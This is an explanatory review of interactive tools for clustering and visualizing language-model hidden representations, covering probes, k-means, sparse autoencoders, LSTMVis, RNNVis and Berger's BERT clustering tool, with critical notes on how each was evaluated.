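# Interactive tools for exploring clustered representations in language models

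## Hidden representations, and why people cluster and draw them

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. To make a prediction, it turns each word of its input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and recomputes that list many times. These lists are the model's hidden representations. Researchers study them to find out what a model has learned about grammar or meaning, because anything the network computes about a word and its surroundings passes through them. Reading the lists directly is impractical because a single number rarely has a clear meaning of its own, and one book can yield a hundred thousand lists. Interactive tools therefore use an algorithm to sort the lists into groups, or to break them into simpler parts, and then draw the result so that a person can look for patterns and trace them back to sentences.

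### From a sentence to vectors

A model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. Many of the tools in this field display BERT, whose base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). For a sentence of ten tokens, the layers therefore produce 120 vectors, or 92,160 numbers, in addition to the ten starting vectors. When a rare word spans several tokens, researchers need a rule for getting one vector for the whole word. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) averages the vectors of the pieces, while other studies keep only the last one.

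Networks differ in how they incorporate information from the rest of the sentence into a token's vector. A recurrent network, the older design, processes the tokens in order. At position *t*, it computes a hidden state from the current token and the hidden state at position *t* − 1, so information about an early word must pass through every step in between to reach a later one.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this chain with the Transformer, the design behind BERT and also behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted sum of information from the other tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms each vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI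 from the Inside*, write the update in layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds its output to a token's vector and leaves the old content in the sum, so traces of the original word can persist through to the last layer.

The word "bank" shows what the additions do. Its starting vector is the same in every sentence, because the lookup depends on the token alone. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) follows four uses of the word through GPT-2 Small, a Transformer that works strictly from left to right, in a paragraph about a woman who deposits a check and later sits by a river. It splits each vector into components that Liu and Han had labelled by inspecting example texts. In a late layer, the strongest components of the first financial "bank" include investment, while those of the first riverside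 "bank" include crouching and body movement. The fourth use, in "then a bank of earth holding the river in place", also has investment among its strongest components. GPT-2 computes that vector before it reaches "of earth", and the preceding words were about counters and vaults. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so its vector for the same word can also draw on the words that follow.

A contextualized embedding is a hidden representation of one occurrence of a word, and it changes with the surrounding sentence. Several small experiments show that these changes track meaning. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), BERT's vector for "bank" in "She sees the bank" is closer to the vectors for "treasury" and "ATM" than to those for "shore" and "beach", while in "She swims toward the bank" it is closer to "shore" and "beach". *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) lists the six nearest neighbours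 of "bank" in a sentence about money and in one about a river, and finds no overlap between the two lists.

These are hand-picked sentences about a word with two unusually distinct meanings. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect more broadly in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model that joins a left-to-right and a right-to-left recurrent network. In every layer of all three models, a single fixed vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation among that word's contextualized embeddings. A word's vectors grow less alike in the upper layers but remain more similar to each other than to the vectors of other words. When an algorithm groups vectors by closeness, a tidy group may therefore reflect only a shared word.

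### Asking a set question: probes

Researchers usually find out what these vectors contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a known linguistic property from them. To test for part of speech, for example, a researcher starts with a corpus in which people have labeled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs the sentences through the model, and trains the probe to predict each label from the word's vector alone. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the vectors carry information about part of speech.

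This conclusion is shakier than it looks, because the probe is itself a learning machine. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using anything about the role the word plays in its sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard English corpus, and kept that tag for the word wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language model's training could have prepared its vectors for this arbitrary scheme, so a probe can master it only by identifying words and memorizing their tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the accuracy on real tags and the accuracy on random ones the probe's selectivity.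 On vectors from ELMo's first layer they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. But the large one is almost as accurate on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Which of ELMo's layers better represents part of speech also depends on the measure. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

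Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that the random control task looks nothing like language. It always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. They proposed a different control, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that all 50 of its main probes, on two much newer models, outperformed controls with shuffled labels.

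Better controls don't fix probing's other main weakness, which is that researchers can train a probe only for a property that somebody has already named and annotated. Belinkov points out that this ties probing to existing datasets, which are often in English and cover a limited set of properties, and that it favours properties the researcher already expected to matter. If a model groups words in a way that no linguist has labelled, probing for nouns and verbs won't reveal it.

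### Clustering first, interpreting afterwards

The alternative is to leave out the labels. A clustering algorithm takes a large set of vectors and puts those that lie close together into the same group. The best-known method, k-means, asks the user for a number of clusters *k* and starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors it has just received, and repeats the two steps until the assignments settle. The procedure pushes down the total squared distance

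$$\sum_{i} \lVert h_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the *i*-th vector and $\mu_{c(i)}$ the centre of its cluster. It tends to stop at a good arrangement and not necessarily the best one, so people usually run it from several starting points.

Clustering might put past-tense verbs in one cluster and place names in another, revealing two properties that would otherwise each need a probe. It can also reveal properties that nobody would have thought to probe for. Berger (2020) chose clusters over probes for this reason in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*.

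The drawback of clustering is that nobody knows beforehand what a cluster means. A probe for verbs is labelled from the start, but a cluster may be just a few thousand word occurrences, and somebody has to read enough of them to guess what they share. Clusters also may not match the senses people expect. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) clustered BERT's vectors for words with several related senses, using a method that merges similar groups step by step up to a threshold. The result looked sensible overall but had more clusters than the words had expected senses. For "newspaper", the algorithm separated the organisation from the physical object, and divided the uses that meant the paper's content between those two groups. This could be an error or a fair reflection of how the senses shade into each other, and the clustering alone can't show which. An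 algorithm set to find *k* clusters will also return *k* clusters whether or not the data contain *k* natural groups.

Belinkov objects that a probe can find information in a vector that the model does not use in its predictions, and this objection also applies to clustering. He cites experiments in which researchers removed a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors. High probe accuracy for a property did not reliably predict a large drop in the model's performance when that property was removed. Likewise, a neat cluster of verbs is evidence of how the vectors are arranged, but showing that the arrangement affects the model's predictions would take an intervention on the model.

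### Drawing the result

Interpretation is therefore the bottleneck, and it needs a person. Visual analytics is meant for this kind of problem. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) says the field "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations" to help people understand and reason about large and complex datasets. Here, the automated analysis is the clustering, and interactive tools let a person work out what the clusters are. This combination is common. *VA + Embeddings STAR* (Huang, Witschard and colleagues, 2023) catalogues 122 pieces of work from 2007 to 2023 that use or display embeddings in this way, for networks and images as well as text.

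Most such tools follow a rule from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". For clustered words, the overview might be a chart with one row per cluster. The user can then zoom and filter to a few clusters, or to words that behave in a certain way, and click a mark in the chart to see the sentences those words appear in, a step known as drill-down. Shneiderman offered the rule as a starting point and added three tasks: relating items, keeping a history of one's actions, and extracting a subset for use elsewhere.

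One chart can rarely show all this, so designers use linked views, which are several charts placed side by side so that a selection in one updates all the others. Suppose one chart shows the lengths of the phrases in each cluster and another shows which clusters appear together. When a user brushes, or drags across, the long phrases in the first chart, the second updates to cover only those phrases. The user can then see how phrase length relates to which clusters appear together, which neither chart shows on its own.

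*The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by specialists in language processing and visualization, argues that interactive displays suit open-ended questions that are hard to state mathematically, but rarely help to confirm a formal hypothesis quantitatively. On this view, a pattern that someone spots in a display is a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately.

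Many displays also include a projection, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots each point's position along them. Barez and colleagues recount that the linguist Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991, to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, do not use straight directions and are designed to keep points that are neighbours in the original space close together on the map. No flat map can preserve all the distances among vectors of 768 numbers, so every projection distorts some of them.

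A projection can still reveal a good deal. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a system in which a user types a word, picks a layer, and sees a UMAP map of the word's representations at that layer. The map covers 1,000 occurrences of the word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. The map for "die" shows three well-separated groups, one for each of three meanings. Within one group, the points are also roughly ordered by how many people died. A probe for word senses would have found the three groups, given the right labels, but it's unlikely that anyone would have prepared labels for the number of deaths.

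A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the assumption that each vector belongs in one group. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden representation as a combination of a few features out of a list of thousands. For a hidden representation $h$, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those activities:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z.$$

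Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative values to zero, $z$ has one entry per feature, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes. The list $z$ is longer than $h$, often four to eight times as long, but training keeps most of its entries at zero. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. One occurrence of "bank" can activate a feature for finance, another for the start of a document and a third for words that follow "the", whereas k-means would assign that occurrence to a single cluster.

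Features, like clusters, come without names. People or other language models describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and the description can hide how coarse the feature is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined publicly available SAEs for GPT-2. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32% of the active features failed to separate different senses of the same word, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better.

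## LSTMVis and RNNVis: exploring the hidden states of recurrent networks

LSTMVis and RNNVis are early interactive tools for exploring hidden representations, dating from 2016 and 2017, when recurrent networks were still the usual choice for language. LSTMVis lets a user mark a phrase and search for others that produce the same pattern in the network's hidden state. RNNVis groups the numbers in the hidden state by which words change them most. Transformers have since replaced the networks these tools display. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes this partly to training efficiency, since Transformers predicted text better for a given number of parameters and made better use of long contexts.

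Recurrent layers have partly returned to language models. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. Each recurrent layer carries about 550,000 numbers from one token to the next, whereas the networks that people examined with LSTMVis and RNNVis had between 50 and 1,500 hidden units per layer. The designs of both tools depend on layers of roughly that smaller size.

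A hidden unit is one position in the hidden state. In a network with 650 units, unit 17 is the 17th number in the list, and it takes a new value after every word. Most of the networks in question were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which carry a second list, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced RNNVis, write the update as

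$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot c_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ afresh at each word, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the result passes into the hidden state, from which the network makes its prediction. A unit whose forget gate stays near 1 can hold its value over many words.

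### LSTMVis: marking a phrase and finding others like it

*Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents LSTMVis, a tool built around a line chart. The words of a text run along the horizontal axis, and each unit has a line that shows its value after every word. An early prototype used a grid of colours instead, which emphasised which units were adjacent, although the order of the units is arbitrary. The line chart also becomes cluttered with several hundred units, so the user has to filter it.

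The user does this by dragging across a phrase and setting a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" at a word if its value is at least $\ell$, and the tool selects the units that stay on through the whole phrase. For a phrase running from word *a* to word *b*, the selected set is

$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\},$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit *c* after word *t*. (Strobelt and colleagues use $h$ for whichever list the user loads. In their experiments they found cell states easier to work with.) Raising the threshold thins out the set. The user can also require the units to be off just before the phrase or just after it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the phrase is "a little prince" and the user first raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6. The user then drops the units that were already on at the preceding word, "of", and finally those that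 remain on at the full stop. What is left is a set of units that switch on for this phrase and off again when it ends.

The tool then searches the rest of the dataset for stretches of text that produce a similar set. For each candidate stretch, it collects the units that are on throughout, $S_2$, and ranks the candidates by how many units they share with the selection, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. It breaks ties in favour of candidates with fewer other units on. Scoring every possible stretch in a dataset of over a million words would take too long, so the tool first discards those in which too few of the selected units are on.

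The user sees the top 50 matches, with each word shaded by how many of the selected units are on. Below them, the tool can show external labels, such as parts of speech. If the user marks a noun phrase and all the matches are noun phrases, they can hypothesize that the selected units track noun phrases. If the matches look random, either the hypothesis or the threshold was probably wrong.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of brackets and digits in which the right answer was known. Each digit gives the depth of nesting at its position, up to four levels. They trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol and then marked an opening bracket followed by a 4. As hoped, several units were on across the fourth level of nesting and off elsewhere. In a second trial, on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, they found single units that switched on at the start of a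 common chord progression and off when it resolved. In English text, they found units for quotation marks, brackets and commas, but rarely found any other unit that was meaningful by itself, which is a good reason to search for sets of units.

### Noun phrases and verb phrases in the Penn Treebank

The main linguistic experiment used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text annotated for grammar. Strobelt and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer to predict the next word, and gave it no grammatical labels. Part of the corpus had labels dividing each sentence into chunks, which are short, non-overlapping phrases. In an example from CLiPS's *Chunking*, a page about a shared task on this problem in 2000, "the current account deficit" is a noun phrase and "will narrow" is a verb phrase.

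When the researchers marked "a very marked improvement" and asked for units that turn off at the end of the phrase, the matches were all noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they marked "has invited" and left the end open, they got verb phrases of various lengths. Other selections gave similar results, with noun phrases returning almost only noun phrases and the beginnings of verb phrases returning mostly verb phrases.

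A handful of searches can't show whether the network separates noun phrases from verb phrases in general, and Strobelt and colleagues state clearly that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis. So, working outside the tool, they computed the set $S_1$ for every multi-word chunk in the labelled data. They encoded each set as a binary vector and used PCA to plot the vectors in two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions.

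This is a sensible follow-up, and it covers far more phrases than anyone could inspect by hand. But it produces only a plot, with no measure of how often the two groups overlap. It also doesn't establish what the units track. Noun phrases consist largely of articles, adjectives and nouns, and verb phrases of auxiliaries and verbs, so a network that tracked only the class of each recent word would produce much the same plot as one that represented whole phrases. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing examples with the same word classes but different phrase structures.

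To evaluate LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues released a live demonstration and the source code, collected comments and feature requests, and reported on the first 300 days in a revised version of the paper. By then around 400 programmers had starred the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and more than 95 had copied it to make their own changes. Other groups had used it on models of business processes and of vague language in privacy policies, and a high-school student had written that they were using it to learn about recurrent networks. The feedback led to practical changes, such as a simpler installation.

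For a specialist tool, the stars and copies are decent evidence of demand, and outside researchers applied it to their own models. But the evaluation didn't test users on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how often someone who marks a phrase and reads the matches reaches a correct conclusion about the network.

### RNNVis: the expected response of a unit to a word

Ming and colleagues thought that plotting a line per unit would not scale to hundreds or thousands of units. They had also found that almost every word changes almost every unit, so inspecting only a few units misses most of the changes. RNNVis therefore starts from a table of how strongly each unit responds to each word.

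Their justification runs as follows. Suppose a network reads a review of *T* words and must then choose between classes such as positive and negative. It gives class *i* a score $u_i^\top h_T$, a weighted sum of the final hidden state, and makes the probability of the class proportional to the exponential of that score. If the hidden state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all the changes along the way, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

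$$\exp(u_i^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(u_i^\top \Delta h_t), \qquad \Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}.$$

Each word thus multiplies the weight of a class by a factor that depends on the word only through the change $\Delta h_t$. Ming and colleagues call this change the model's response to the word.

The same word produces different changes in different contexts, so they take the average. If the word *w* occurs $n_w$ times in the data, the estimated expected response is

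$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \Delta h_t .$$

The expected response to a word is a list with one number per unit, the unit's average change when the word occurs. If "for" occurs twice and a unit goes from 0.1 to 0.6 the first time and from 0.3 to 0.5 the second, the changes are 0.5 and 0.2, so the unit's expected response to "for" is 0.35. To explain a unit, RNNVis lists the words with the largest expected responses, ignoring the sign.

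Because $\Delta h_t$ is a difference, $\hat{s}(w)$ equals the average state after the word minus the average state before it, so it depends partly on what usually precedes the word. Two prepositions that both tend to follow nouns will therefore have somewhat similar expected responses, regardless of how the network processes them.

For LSTMs, Ming and colleagues measure the change in the cell state, $\Delta c_t$, reasoning that it holds long-term memory. This is reasonable for seeing what the network stores, but the product formula no longer applies because the network predicts from the hidden state. The output gate, whose values change at every word, controls how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state.

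*Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) reports how well a simple linear classifier can predict the next word from each kind of internal vector in a two-layer LSTM, using that vector alone. It measures this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The LSTM itself scored 66.5. The classifier scored 70 from the second layer's hidden state, but its perplexity from that layer's cell state was several orders of magnitude higher than from most other vectors. Giving every word in the vocabulary equal probability would have scored 14,787, so the classifier was probably making confident mistakes, and cell states may still contain information about the next word. But a pattern in the cell state, in either LSTMVis or RNNVis, may have little to do with what the network is about to predict.

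### Clustering units and words together

With 10,000 words and 600 units, the table of expected responses has 6 million entries. Ming and colleagues treat it as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node, here words and units. A line joins every word to every unit, and its weight is the expected response. The researchers then cluster the words and units at the same time, so that the words in each cluster are matched with the units that respond to them.

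Dhillon introduced the method in *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* to group documents and their words together. It aims to split the graph into pieces by cutting edges with as little total weight as possible. Finding the best cut exactly is too slow, so the algorithm approximates it. It rescales the table so that very common items don't dominate, then computes the table's leading singular vectors. These are paired lists of coordinates, one for the rows and one for the columns, that capture the strongest patterns in the table. The coordinates place words and units in the same space, where k-means can group them together.

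RNNVis clusters units and dictionary words. It averages over every occurrence of "bank" and puts the word in one cluster, so the display can't separate the river sense from the financial one. Berger's later tool could in principle separate them, because it clusters the vectors of individual occurrences.

RNNVis draws each unit as a small square and packs the units of a cluster into a rectangle, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. It stacks the chips in a column and arranges the word clusters in a ring beside them, as word clouds in which the most typical words are largest. A band between a chip and a cloud shows the average expected response of those units to those words. The band's width shows the strength of the response, and its colour shows the sign (orange for positive, blue for negative). Clicking on a chip highlights its clouds, and clicking on a word colours every square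 by its response to that word. Another panel shows the spread of responses behind each average, which is useful for words whose effect varies a lot with context. The implementation can handle about 20 clusters and 2,000 units.

The averages don't show how a network processes a particular sentence, so RNNVis has another view for that. The user types in a sentence, and the tool draws a glyph for each word, a small bar chart with one bar per cluster of units. The part of each bar above the zero line shows the sum of the cluster's positive values after that word, and the part below shows the sum of its negative values, both divided by the number of units in the cluster. Coloured caps at the ends of the bar show how much the word changed each sum.

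A row of markers along the top of the glyph shows how much of each cluster's content carried over from the previous word. For a cluster *H*, the amount preserved is

$$\beta_t = \sum_{j \in H} |h_{t-1,j}| \, \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{h_{t,j}}{h_{t-1,j}}\right)\right).$$

A unit that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes 0.6, one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 contributes 0.5, and one that flips from 0.8 to −0.2 contributes nothing. The markers show the sum of these contributions as a fraction of the cluster's current total, so a low marker means most of what the cluster holds is new.

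### Prepositions, modal verbs and Shakespeare's pronouns

Ming and colleagues describe what a deep learning expert found when exploring several networks trained on the Penn Treebank. The expert was a co-author, as was the one in the sentiment study below. In the smallest LSTM, with 200 units per layer and ten clusters, one word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for", "by" and "as", and another contained modal verbs such as "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, though many of these play a similar role before a noun ("her", "our", "its"). Two units responded strongly to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. LSTMVis would have missed the unit with the negative response, because its selection keeps only values above a threshold.

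The expert then compared a plain recurrent network with an LSTM, each with 600 units per layer. The plain network's units changed much more at each word. Ming and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's smaller changes may help it retain information for longer, which fits the way its gates work. But the display compares the plain network's hidden state with the LSTM's cell state. These are different quantities on different scales, so I would not conclude much from the size of the difference.

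A similar comparison with a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simplified relative of the LSTM, is less convincing. The GRU's responses looked closer to the LSTM's, and the paper suggests this may explain why the two perform alike. But in the paper's own results, the LSTM performed better. At 600 units per layer, perplexity on the test set (lower is better) was 93.5 for the LSTM, 116.4 for the GRU and 119.9 for the plain network.

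In LSTMs trained on a million words of Shakespeare, "hath", "dost" and "art" appeared in the same cloud as "have", "do" and "are". The networks responded to most old words in nearly the same way as to their modern counterparts. "Thou" and "you" were an exception, though a probe for "second-person pronoun" would have grouped them together. Ming and colleagues asked a specialist in classic literature, who pointed out that in Shakespeare's time "thou" was singular and informal while "you" was plural or polite. The researchers did not test this after-the-fact explanation, for instance by checking whether the network's responses to "you" differ between polite and plural uses.

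### Diagnosing a model of restaurant reviews

For the second case study, Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They used 20,000 short reviews, leaving out those with three stars, and kept a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. When an expert in natural language processing set the number of clusters to two, the words split, as one would expect, into a cloud of negative words such as "never" and "not" and a cloud of positive words such as "love", "awesome" and "helpful".

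The expert also used the glyphs to compare "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in reverse order. At "though", the units associated with negative words changed much more in the first sentence, where the word follows praise, than in the second, where it follows a complaint. The network evidently doesn't assign "though" a fixed sentiment. One pair of sentences can't show whether it has learned that "though" signals a change in sentiment, because the two hidden states already differed before the word.

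Then the expert noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, although both occur in the reviews. Suspecting that the network handled negative reviews less well, the team looked at the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. They repeated negative reviews until the classes were equal (a step known as over-sampling) and trained the network again. "Bad", "worst" and "rude" now appeared in the negative cloud, and accuracy went up:

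| Training data | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 3:1 positive | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| Balanced by over-sampling | 91.52 | 91.91 |

A gain of 3.3 points on a test set of about 2,000 reviews is more than chance differences between reviews would usually produce, but it may not reflect a better model. Ming and colleagues don't state whether they balanced the data before or after splitting off the test set. If they did it before, copies of the same negative review could have ended up in both the training set and the test set, which would inflate the score. The mix of reviews in the test set would also have changed, so the scores before and after balancing wouldn't be directly comparable. Always answering "positive" scores about 75% on the original mix and 50% on a balanced one. Ming and colleagues also don't report separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews,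 which would have tested the expert's suspicion directly.

Counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance in seconds. The display helped by giving someone a reason to count them, but this worked only because the expert knew which words should be there.

Ming and colleagues also individually interviewed two machine learning researchers and two graduate students who knew both machine learning and visualization. Each got a guided tour and a presentation of the Penn Treebank study, then explored the two review models and guessed which performed better. All four picked the retrained one, explaining that it captured more of the obviously negative words.

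Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in sixteen, so the score alone is weak evidence. The participants' explanations are stronger evidence because they show that the participants were using the display. But the case was easy, because the two models differed in a single known way and the word clouds showed a visible sign of the difference. A model can also respond strongly to "worst" and still misjudge reviews, so the cue the participants relied on won't always identify the better model.

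The participants liked the tool, and one said it helped more with debugging than training logs did. All four said they understood the visual encoding after the introduction, though one had at first mistaken the memory chips for layers of the network. The same person asked for a short document explaining the techniques behind the tool. Another participant wanted the sentence view to include the model's predictions, so that users could see the effect of changes in the hidden state.

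*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* later made the related criticism that neither LSTMVis nor RNNVis shows how whole hidden states are distributed, or which regions of the hidden-state space correspond to which predictions. Its tool uses t-SNE to plot each hidden state as a point, coloured by the prediction the network would make if the text stopped there. In one film review, the path of points starts on the positive side and crosses to the negative side as the network reads.

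## Berger's 2020 tool: from clustered BERT embeddings to three views

Matthew Berger of Vanderbilt University presented his tool at the IEEE VIS conference in October 2020. It sorts the contextualized embeddings of a whole book into 50 clusters, then draws three charts that show how exclusively words belong to each cluster, how long each cluster's unbroken runs are, and which clusters appear together in a sentence. Like the t-SNE tool for recurrent networks, it treats each hidden representation as a single point, but it doesn't plot those points. Every mark in the charts comes from counting cluster labels, so anyone can reproduce them by hand on a few sentences and see where they might mislead.

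### From a book to 50 clusters

The tool takes a list of sentences, runs each through the case-sensitive version of base BERT, and extracts one vector of 768 numbers per word from the layer the user chooses. The paper uses two books from Project Gutenberg, *Scottish Cathedrals and Abbeys* for the main results and *Moby Dick* for one illustration. Berger's test corpora yielded between 75,000 and 250,000 vectors each, so a cluster holds 1,500 to 5,000 word occurrences on average.

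BERT splits rare words into pieces, and the tool uses the vector of the last piece for the whole word. This rule comes from a study of probes by Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. Later tests support it for grammatical features such as tense or case. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine ways of combining the pieces, in nine languages and two multilingual models, and found that the last piece nearly always beat the first for these features. The gap was largest for the case of Finnish nouns, where a probe on multilingual BERT got 90.7% right from the last piece and 33.0% from the first. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) also found the last piece better in 98% of its tasks.

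For recognizing names, though, Ács and colleagues found the first piece better than the last. The choice of piece probably has a modest effect on clusters of English words, because multilingual BERT splits only about 14% of English words and the choice matters less in English than in Finnish. But a book about Scottish abbeys is full of place names and architectural terms, so a larger share of its words may well be split, and many of those will be names.

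K-means then sorts the vectors into *k* = 50 clusters, and a bad choice of starting centres can make the result much worse. In *k-means++*, Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006) ran k-means on 10,000 artificial points scattered around 25 well-separated centres. The squared-distance score averaged 48,050 with random starting centres and 15.8 with their own method of choosing them. Random starts tend to leave two true groups sharing one centre, and k-means can't separate them afterwards.

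Their method picks the first centre at random from the data. It then picks each further centre from the remaining points, choosing point $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} D(x')^2},$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest centre chosen so far. Points far from every existing centre are therefore the likeliest picks. Arthur and Vassilvitskii prove that the expected score is at most $8(\ln k + 2)$ times the best possible one. For *k* = 50 that factor is about 47, so the theorem rules out disasters but doesn't promise a good clustering.

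Berger adapted this scheme by limiting the starting centres to unique words, so two occurrences of the same word can't both be starting centres. The stated reason is robustness. A book contains thousands of occurrences of "the", and without the limit a very common word could supply several of the 50 starting centres. The procedure then runs k-means from several starts and keeps the result with the lowest total squared distance. The limit applies only to the starting centres, which can then move, so two clusters can still end up splitting the occurrences of "the".

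Berger reports that this procedure produces stable clusters, partly because there are so many vectors, but gives no figures. Stability has a standard definition, which the paper's own reference on the subject sets out (von Luxburg (2010), *Clustering stability*). One runs the algorithm on two random samples of the data, extends both results to the same *n* points by assigning each point to its nearest centre, and measures how often the two clusterings disagree:

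$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i))\}.$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the cluster of point $x_i$, and $\pi$ ranges over all ways of renaming the clusters, since cluster 7 in one run may be cluster 31 in the other. A value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the points change cluster even under the best renaming. Computing this for two halves of a book would have been a quick check.

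Even a very low value would not show that 50 is the right number. von Luxburg explains that an idealized k-means, one that always finds the best arrangement, becomes perfectly stable on large samples for almost any *k*, even if the data don't contain *k* groups. Stability is more informative for the practical algorithm, because with too many clusters the algorithm tends to settle into different arrangements from different starts. Keeping the best of several starts, as Berger does, brings it closer to the idealized version, which makes stability less informative about *k*. The favourable results for the practical algorithm apply to data with around 10 true clusters, and von Luxburg warns against extending them to around 100. Berger used 50 clusters in every experiment and gives no reason for the number.

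### Three tasks and the probes they stand in for

To decide what the charts should show, Berger grouped existing probes into three broad tasks.

One task is to judge how much context a cluster captures. A word like "place", which has several senses, depends more on its surroundings than punctuation does. This task stands in for probes of part of speech, semantic role (who did something and to whom) and tense. Another is to judge whether a cluster forms meaningful phrases, in place of probes that divide a sentence into chunks, pick out named entities or recover its nested phrase structure. The last is to find relationships between clusters, which covers probes of relations between entities, dependencies (which word modifies or governs which) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

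Liu and colleagues had already run several of these probes on the same cased 12-layer BERT, using a linear classifier. For comparison, they ran them on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. All scores are out of 100:

| Task | Probe | GloVe | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of speech | 90.49 | 96.95 |
| Phrases | Chunking | 62.28 | 92.64 |
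| Phrases | Named entities | 53.22 | 82.71 |
| Relationships | Dependency between two words | 74.14 | 88.76 |
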